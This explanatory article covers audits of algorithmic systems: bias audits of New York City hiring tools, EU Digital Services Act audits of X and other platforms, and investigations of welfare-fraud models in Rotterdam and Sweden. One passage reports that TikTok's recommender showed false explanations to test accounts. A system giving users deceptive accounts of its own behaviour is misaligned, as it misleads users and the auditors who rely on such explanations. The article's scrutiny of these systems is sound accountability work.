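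Employers have a stronger case than the low numbers suggest. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule applies to them, and an employer that really does rely on its recruiters has nothing to audit. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level* likewise advises employers that the law applies only if they primarily use such tools in their decisions. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 also gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost an employer far more than the fines for not publishing. Federal authorities have not promised to protect employers that disclose results under a local law.

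This incentive may also skew the published results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports collected for *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. The tools may really treat groups that equally. But employers with bad results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, so the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

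Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they start to use a covered tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. A register would save researchers a great deal of searching, but it would not settle who is covered, because employers that consider themselves exempt would not register. To settle that, the city would also have to require employers that use hiring software and claim an exemption to explain why they are exempt.

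### What the published audits contained

Six researchers on Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours collecting and extracting data from every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They gathered 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. That comparison is only suggestive, because much tracking software does not score or select applicants.

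Just over half of the audits, 53%, had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% in *Null Compliance*, which is a share of ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 20 ratios, besides those that equal 1.00 by definition. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The ratios in a real audit are not independent, but the calculation shows how a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

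The 53% could also be too low, because auditors often did not know applicants' race or sex. This information was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for a large majority of applicants in several. The law requires auditors to leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the missing people could matter. For each group, they imagined that everyone with unknown details belonged to it, and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that could result:

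lowest rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known members who advanced + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women advance, giving women an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all 400 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 270 ÷ 1,400, or 19%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 400 advanced instead, the women's rate would be 48%, well above the men's 30%. An employer that publishes only the 0.90 ratio does not disclose this range.

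On these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second estimate is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

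Employers and auditors have a reasonable defence, because applicants can choose not to disclose these details and the city bars auditors from inferring them with software. Guessing someone's race from a name or address would also introduce errors. But an employer usually knows how many of the applicants who didn't disclose these details were advanced by its tool, and could publish that number without guessing anything about them. In the example, that number would narrow the range considerably.

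A second weakness is that the city lets audits pool data from several employers, such as a retailer and a bank that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1,500 of 5,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Bank | 150 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 0.40 |
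| Pooled data | 1,650 of 5,500 | 1,560 of 5,500 | 0.95 |

The bank can post the 0.95 on its website, even though women who apply there are less than half as likely as men to advance. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Several employers posted apparently identical results, mostly for tools from the vendor HireVue, possibly because their audits used the same data.

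Pooling employers' data has a legitimate purpose, because a company that hires 30 people a year may not have enough data for a meaningful audit, and a company buying a tool for the first time has none. To serve both, an auditor could publish the pooled result alongside each large employer's own result.

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the city allows when there is too little historical data. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. At least one audit used randomly generated scores for fake applicants, which would give similar results for every group no matter how the real tool behaved. The city chose not to set standards for test data, saying it wanted to allow flexibility and let best practices develop. It does require auditors to explain how they got the data, so a careful reader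 can spot a case like this.

Other faults are harder to excuse. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to consider when they chose the comparison group. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit each year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the old web address, so the public could no longer see the earlier results there.

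Despite these gaps, some companies made strong claims about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when demographic details were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors complained of serious trouble getting the data they needed, which may explain why an audit was narrow but doesn't justify broad claims based on it.

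### The state reviews the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of the city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which itself conducts audits under the law. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's policies, made test complaints by telephone and rechecked the agency's review of 32 companies.

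The agency had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified. The comparison therefore covers companies that had at least tried to comply and leaves out employers that published no audit.

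DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the agency's procedures. Staff had not used the agency's formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise the agency lacks. The number of actual violations among the 17 potential ones remains unknown because the agency declined to investigate all of them fully, though it said it might review some.

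The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. Its commissioner at the time had made a similar case to the City Council six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this, preferred to educate employers first, and had not received many complaints.

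The complaint about resources is fair, since the council gave a consumer protection agency a technical job without the staff to do it. The small number of complaints about hiring tools is much weaker evidence. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two during the period the Comptroller examined. One reason may be that, according to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, were misdirected and never reached the agency. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even if 311 had directed every call correctly, an applicant who received no notice would be unlikely to know that a tool had been involved.

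Accounts differ on whether the agency has to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it may do so but rarely does. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) partly supports the Comptroller's view, because it says the agency's commissioner can issue subpoenas, though mainly in consumer cases. With that power, the agency could ask an employer that has no audit report which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. Researchers and applicants cannot compel an employer to answer.

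The agency agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its complaint instructions, train its staff, track complaints from start to finish, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. As a result, the agency might review published audits more carefully but never contact employers that hadn't published one.

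### Enforcement in 2026

The agency changed direction in 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, had previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. He told the City Council in May that the agency had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). This weakens the argument about resources, although Levine planned to use the first new positions to implement major new laws.

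Levine's testimony also listed the year's enforcement successes, including $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. None of the listed cases concerned Local Law 144. The agency may have had smaller cases or unannounced investigations, but the list suggests that hiring audits were not among its priorities in the first half of the year. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) selected important developments in employment AI law, and their item on Local Law 144 was still the Comptroller's audit from the previous December.

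Levine may also have doubts about this kind of law. *Remarks as Prepared* (Levine, 2026), an April speech on companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, rejected "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" as the solution to large imbalances of power. Levine preferred clear limits such as a minimum wage, which protect people whether or not they understand an algorithm. The speech was not about hiring audits, but the criticism fits Local Law 144 well, since the law expects applicants to find a table of impact ratios and decide whether to apply. An equivalent limit for hiring tools might be a minimum impact ratio, though employers could meet it by adjusting their numbers without making the tool better at choosing people.

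A city bill introduced in May would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. By October, Levine was describing an AI strategy that relied on enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

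Lawyers are telling employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In November WilmerHale advised companies to list the hiring tools they use and decide which records to keep before the agency contacts them. DLA Piper had already warned employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the legal requirements, and suggested having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege. Such a review could lead an employer to correct a bad audit, but the privilege would usually let the employer keep the lawyers' findings from the agency and from the applicants the tool had screened.

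## Europe's platform audits and X's change of auditor

The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines that need an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act, whereas New York's agency did not know which employers needed one. The Commission can list a service once about 10% of the EU's population, or roughly 45 million people, uses it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The list includes services from Meta, Google, TikTok, X and AliExpress, as well as several pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit.

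### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the act requires each listed service to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor judges whether the service complies with duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, children's safety and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees). The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" it creates, for example to elections or children's health, and take effective measures to reduce them.

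The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer questions in person or in writing. Under the Commission's delegated regulation, the auditor must analyse algorithmic systems that matter to compliance, and test them if it has "reasonable doubts". The platform must also hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge itself, such as the number of hours within which an answer to a complaint counts as "timely".

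The act also restricts who may audit a platform. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it, as the plants in Gujarat could under the old system.

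The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single "negative" makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why. If an opinion isn't "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has one month to respond in an "audit implementation report". The platform may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information. Only the Commission can penalize a platform after a bad audit, and it must first conduct its own investigation.

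### FTI's audit of X

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, which worked on its audit from March to August 2024. X later published FTI's report as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*.

One of FTI's findings concerns Article 34(2), which requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and data practices affect each risk. FTI read X's 2023 risk assessment and questioned the staff who worked on it. For each risk, X had scored the danger before any precautions, listed its precautions ("controls"), and scored the danger that remained.

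FTI took the sale of illegal products and services as its example. X had identified five ways such sales could cause harm. It listed five controls, which were contacts with outside bodies such as the police and reports of historical data. None of the controls related directly to any of the five harms, and X had not estimated how much any of them would help. X still halved its score for the risk. It described the remaining danger only as the possibility that bad actors would adapt and continue, and it did not state how much risk it was willing to accept.

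FTI's conclusion was "negative", and a reader can follow its reasoning. FTI showed that X had no stated basis for claiming to have halved the risk from illegal goods. It did not measure how many illegal goods people sold on X or show that the controls had failed.

FTI also criticised how X assessed "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some offending posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI wanted X to assess it as a source of risk too, since the posts stay on the platform.

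FTI also gave X a "negative" on the duty to reduce risks in Article 35(1). X told FTI that it judged its controls by how much offending content its systems had missed and users had reported. This is a poor measure on its own, because reports also fall when users give up on reporting. FTI recommended that X set an objective for each control, test it and collect data on the results. It also recommended that X check users' ages, because X relied on what users said about themselves.

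X did not give FTI everything it asked for. X said it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, but FTI never saw that document. FTI also asked several times for the risk assessment's supporting documents, which the law requires X to keep for three years. X did not supply them, so FTI recorded "no conclusion" on that duty. FTI could not interview some of the experts it needed to ask about controls, and some of the evidence it received was redacted. The act gave FTI a right to all relevant data, but FTI had no power of its own to enforce that right.

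FTI was not always strict. It wrote that X had been "non-compliant" because it finished its first risk assessment late, but rated that duty "positive with comments". It did the same with X's records of removed advertisements. FTI rated X "positive" on the duty to explain its algorithms to regulators, based largely on X's written assurance that it would do so and evidence that it had once given the Commission a presentation.

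### X's reply and its next auditor

X accepted some of the smaller recommendations. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X reported that it had repaired its contact pages in several languages and expanded its public explanation of recommender systems. But it declined to follow FTI's recommendations on Articles 34(2) and 35(1). The Commission was already investigating X under both provisions, and X argued that the law was uncertain and that the Commission's decision might conflict with FTI's findings. Under "alternative measures", X wrote "Not applicable". X responded to FTI's finding about the missing papers by saying that it stored all its risk assessments in a dedicated folder, but this does not establish that it had kept the supporting documents.

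X had a reasonable case for delaying age checks, because they are expensive and intrusive and the Commission was preparing guidelines on protecting minors. The case for delay is weaker for FTI's advice to measure whether controls reduce risk, because it is hard to imagine the Commission penalising X for measuring this.

X hired the accounting firm BDO for its second audit, which covered August 2024 to June 2025. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It rates 51 other requirements "positive" or "positive with comments". Another 14 requirements concerned situations that had not come up during the audit period, such as a crisis or a regulator's request for data, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures.

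BDO called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" and said that without the ten gaps it would have been "positive with comments". The label is confusing, because a reader who sees only the word "negative" might think BDO had found that X broke the law. Under the rule BDO cites, an overall "negative" requires a negative conclusion on at least one obligation, and BDO had not reached any. BDO also wrote that it lacked the evidence to form a conclusion on X's compliance, which in financial auditing would lead to a disclaimer of opinion.

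The two firms also differed on the duty to protect minors under Article 28(1), which BDO did assess. FTI had rated X "negative", and X had declined to introduce stronger age checks. A year later, BDO rated X "positive" or "positive with comments". X may have improved its protections in the meantime, or BDO may have applied a lower standard.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reports that of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert argues that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold its opinions. The sequence of events makes this plausible but doesn't establish X's motive. Changing auditors can also be healthy, and some other EU laws require it periodically so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. If the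 Commission required each new auditor to report on its predecessor's unresolved findings, switching would be less useful to a company that wants an easier audit.

### The dispute over disclaimers

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. According to Albert, the group's guidance often advises auditors to withhold a conclusion on obligations that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold unseen evidence that would change the auditor's conclusion. BDO made a similar argument about X. It said it could not identify all the relevant risks or design adequate tests because it had not received enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if they approve a platform's conduct and the Commission later finds a violation.

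Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for matters under investigation. Holznagel rejects several possible excuses for omitting these matters. Confidentiality would justify removing passages from the public report, but not skipping the assessment. A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a gap, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The right against self-incrimination would be a weak excuse because it gives companies only limited protection, and the auditors had not raised it.

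Holznagel has the better argument, though the auditors have some support in the law. Both the act and the delegated regulation anticipate that an auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion, but this helps the auditors only if an investigation makes them unable to reach one. FTI lacked evidence about what X had done because X withheld its papers, whereas an auditor keeps the same right to the platform's data and staff when the Commission opens a case. Someone else may always know more than the auditor, but the auditor can address this by stating in the report what evidence it relies on. FTI published its conclusions despite the open investigation and added that they did not prejudge any official proceedings.

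In the first round, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Investigations can take years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and when it issued its first decision two years later, it still had not ruled on X's handling of systemic risks. Under the industry's approach, the public could go that long without an independent opinion on the duties that most worried the regulator. The Commission could settle the matter by stating whether it accepts these disclaimers, but Albert wrote that it had not formally done so as of December 2025.

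### Two rounds of opinions

KPMG (2026) compared the conclusions in the first two rounds of audits and described a "steady improvement".

| Conclusion on an obligation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system looking effective. The shares of positive, positive with comments and negative conclusions it reports add up to 100% in each round, which suggests that it left out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. Leaving these out can make results look better even if nothing changes at the platforms. In a hypothetical first year, auditors reach 100 conclusions, of which 72 are positive, 17 are positive with comments and 11 are negative. If the only change the next year is that auditors withhold five of the negative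 conclusions because of new investigations, the negative share falls to 6% (6 of 95) and the positive share rises to 76% (72 of 95). This example doesn't show that withheld conclusions caused the real change, and platforms probably did fix some problems that auditors had found. KPMG notes that the Commission's investigations still constrain the overall opinions.

The overall opinions are even less informative. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, reports that all but one of the 19 audits in the first round included negative conclusions. Under the one-negative rule, a platform that fails a single minor duty gets the same overall result as one that fails twenty.

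Albert found that X was the only service with any negative conclusions in the first round on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers, and the rest did well. Most auditors checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked its risks to countermeasures, but few questioned whether the platform had judged the risks correctly. Platforms must assess risks before they launch a feature that could have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for instance, each recommended a clearer policy on when this duty applies, but did not say in those recommendations whether a feature already launched should have had such an assessment.

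### Testing and paperwork

In the first round, auditors inspected documents and settings far more than they measured how algorithms behaved. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for three rules that are hard to verify from documents alone: users must be able to change how a platform recommends content to them, platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, and advertisers may not target people through profiling based on sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation.

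| | Choice over recommendations | Advertising to minors | Advertising with sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Stated that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Relied on a list of permitted targeting options that left out sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that users could find and change the setting | Accepted the age that users had stated | Noted who was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign |
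| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the year | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating | Tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations and KPMG's keyword check were real tests, but both had limits. EY established that the settings had some influence but did not measure how much. KPMG's check would catch an advertisement that used a forbidden word, but an advertiser might reach much the same people by targeting their viewing habits. For Facebook and Instagram, accepting a user's stated age does not address users who lie about it, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

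Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG disclosed the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims without published figures. An auditor that admits what it could not test may therefore make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor made unsupported claims.

One cause of the weak testing may be that auditors did not decide what the law required. Holznagel found that EY's audit criteria for Facebook often just copied the wording of the act, sometimes adding Meta's own definition. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Article 38, for example, gives users the right to recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook did not keep users on that option after they chose it. EY did not mention the problem or say whether the law requires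 the choice to last.

EY inspected code and documentation for YouTube's recommender system and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But in the same report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel calls this a white flag. A code inspection can confirm which signals a recommender uses, but not whether it steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting.

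Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users. An auditor could create accounts for fictional 15-year-olds and adults, give them the same interests and compare the advertisements they receive. If the teenagers who watch football videos see more advertisements for football boots than other teenagers do, the platform may be profiling them. Earlier research cited in the paper used this kind of method to expose a false explanation on TikTok, which an auditor relying on the platform's own explanations would have repeated. TikTok told some accounts that it had recommended videos because "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. This explanation appeared on 34% of the videos they received.

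Simulated users have limits too, because they don't behave quite like people and the results can change with session length or account setup. Auditors can deal with this better than outside researchers because they can compare the results with the platform's internal records. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

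### The third round and the Commission's decisions

Platforms began publishing their third round of audits in late November 2026. Some reports had not yet appeared by December 1, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Most companies now measure their protection of minors against the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, so auditors have firmer criteria than FTI had when it first examined X.

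Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive users to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had kept FTI after the first negative opinion, which suggests that auditors can criticize a client without being replaced, but it did not change its policy after either opinion.

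X's latest risk assessment shows why disclaimers still matter. The Commission is investigating whether Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated sexual images of people without their consent. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images that people create elsewhere. An auditor could ask why X said so little about its own chatbot, but an auditor that follows the industry's guidance will give no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

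The European Commission has treated audits as evidence that it is free to reject. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million for deceptive "verified" checkmarks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Its decision answers an argument that X had based on the conclusions of its independent auditor, FTI, about the archive. FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, had written that the archive complied with the law. It noted that users might find the archive impractical to search, but treated this as a matter for improvement. The Commission found that the archive was neither properly searchable nor reliable, and that X had broken the law.

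Accounting firms want to avoid this kind of contradiction. But FTI's comments at least gave the public an early warning about the archive's search function, which a disclaimer would not have done. Audits have been less useful to the Commission as a source of cases. It opened its investigation of X before FTI began work, and Albert could not tell whether FTI's negative findings on systemic risks influenced the part that remained open. AliExpress's first auditor gave no opinion on the company's main risk duties, yet the Commission has since fined the company €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

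In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out, as reported in Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls X, is also trying to overturn the fine in court, and the United States says it will join the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

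Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the three services have until the end of December 2026 to meet the act's extra obligations. Their first audits should therefore be due by the end of 2027. OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT.

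## Welfare fraud algorithms in Rotterdam and Sweden

The auditors of X and Facebook had a legal right to the platforms' data, but journalists who wanted to examine the software governments use to look for welfare fraud had to rely on freedom-of-information laws. These laws let anyone request public records but allow officials to withhold some of them. Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, eventually gave reporters a working copy of its model, while Sweden's Social Insurance Agency would not even tell them how many people its model had flagged.

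### How Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build to score each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1 for the risk that they were breaking the rules. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that officials ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Investigations ranged from requests for bank statements to home visits, where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part of their benefits or lead to large repayment demands.

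The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which checked up to nine details in a person's record, such as whether the person was female, and produced a number. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combined all the numbers into the score. The city had trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud".

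Because the model had so many trees, the same trait could raise one person's score sharply and barely affect another's. Someone had to run the model to find out how being a woman or a parent affected scores, because nobody could work that out by reading the code.

### The city audit office's warning

Rotterdam's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's algorithms first and published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. According to the report's summary, the city had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with final responsibility for them, and no evaluations of whether they worked better than older methods. Nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the fraud model, and people called in for a new check could not find out what part the model had played. The office also warned that one input, low literacy, could act as a proxy for another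 characteristic and bias the results.

The city's executive accepted all six of the office's recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) used the report to ask the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. In July the city drew up a plan to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). It also started a public register of algorithms.

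Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. A WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund links the pause to the auditors' findings. The city told reporters that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after it changed the inputs four times. Both explanations may be true. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, dates the end of the model to 2023 and credits the journalists, but by then the city had not used it for well over a year.

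### How reporters got the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED on the Rotterdam story, sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam first released the source code for building the model, a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after months of negotiation, it also agreed to hand over the trained model file. The file mattered more than the code because the reporters could enter a person's details into it and get a score.

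Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts showing how often each value occurred in it. The reporters found real people's records in the code behind the charts, without names, telephone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to keep it under restricted access until they had published. They therefore got their fullest access partly by accident. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

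### What the reporters could test

Braun and colleagues set the high-risk threshold so that 10% of the people in the training data scored above it, the same share that the city used. They then compared real groups by their high-risk rates, the share of each group above the threshold, much as New York's hiring audits compare selection rates.

This comparison can't separate the effect of being a parent from the effects of other traits that parents tend to share. To isolate the effect of a single characteristic, the reporters copied the whole dataset, changed only that characteristic for everyone, and ran the model again.

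| | Comparing real groups | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Almost 1.7 times the overall high-risk rate | 1.09 times, for a parent of one child |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk as those who had | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Women | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

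About 17% of parents scored above the high-risk threshold, but when the reporters changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, only about 11% did. Most of the difference came from other characteristics, such as having been in a relationship. Other characteristics partly hid the effect of being a woman, so the gap between women and men grew when the reporters isolated gender. When they changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch.

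The reporters also combined characteristics and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. The comparison is extreme because they built the profiles from traits they already knew raised the score, but it shows how much the effects could add up for one person.

Young people were seriously underrepresented in the training data, which included only 52 people under 27 when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. The scores of thousands of young people were therefore based on very few cases. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Many were in the data because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the scores could also have reflected whom the city's investigators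 tended to target.

In an internal evaluation, Rotterdam rated the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more rule-breakers found per investigation, and random checks find 21 in every 100 people, the model would find about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her assessment is harsher than the city's, but either would be unimpressive for a system that sent investigators into people's homes.

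Reading the code also revealed a script that testing the scores could not have uncovered. The city's programmers had written it to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used the script.

The reporters still lacked the labels showing which people had broken the rules, so they could show that women scored higher than men, but not whether women were more or less likely to have committed fraud than men with the same score. They also tested the 2020–2021 version on unrepresentative data, although a second run on artificial records gave mostly similar results. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions itself.

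### What Sweden refused to release

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, has used machine learning to look for benefit fraud since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International USA. One of its models scored parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The agency sent the highest-scoring applicants to its "control" department, which handles suspected cheating, rather than to the caseworkers who deal with ordinary mistakes.

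Lighthouse Reports asked for information in October 2021, and the agency refused. Over the next three years it also declined to disclose the model's code, its inputs, any recent tests for discrimination, and whether it had trained its models on random samples. When the reporters asked for figures that they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports, the agency said the figures were confidential. A senior official wrote of one reporter, "let's hope we are done with him!", in an email that was still copied to the reporter.

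After the agency refused to release the data, the reporters requested and received the same dataset from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had used it for a 2018 report, which concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and kept using machine learning. The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

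This gave the reporters the results of the investigations, which they had lacked in Rotterdam. They could calculate how often the model was right. They could also use the random cases to estimate how often, across all 977,730 applications, it flagged people who had made no mistake. The table gives each group's rate divided by the rate for the opposite group, so 1.00 would mean equal treatment.

| | Selected by the model | Flagged despite making no mistake | Flag was correct |
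|---|---|---|---|
| Women | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| People with a foreign background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
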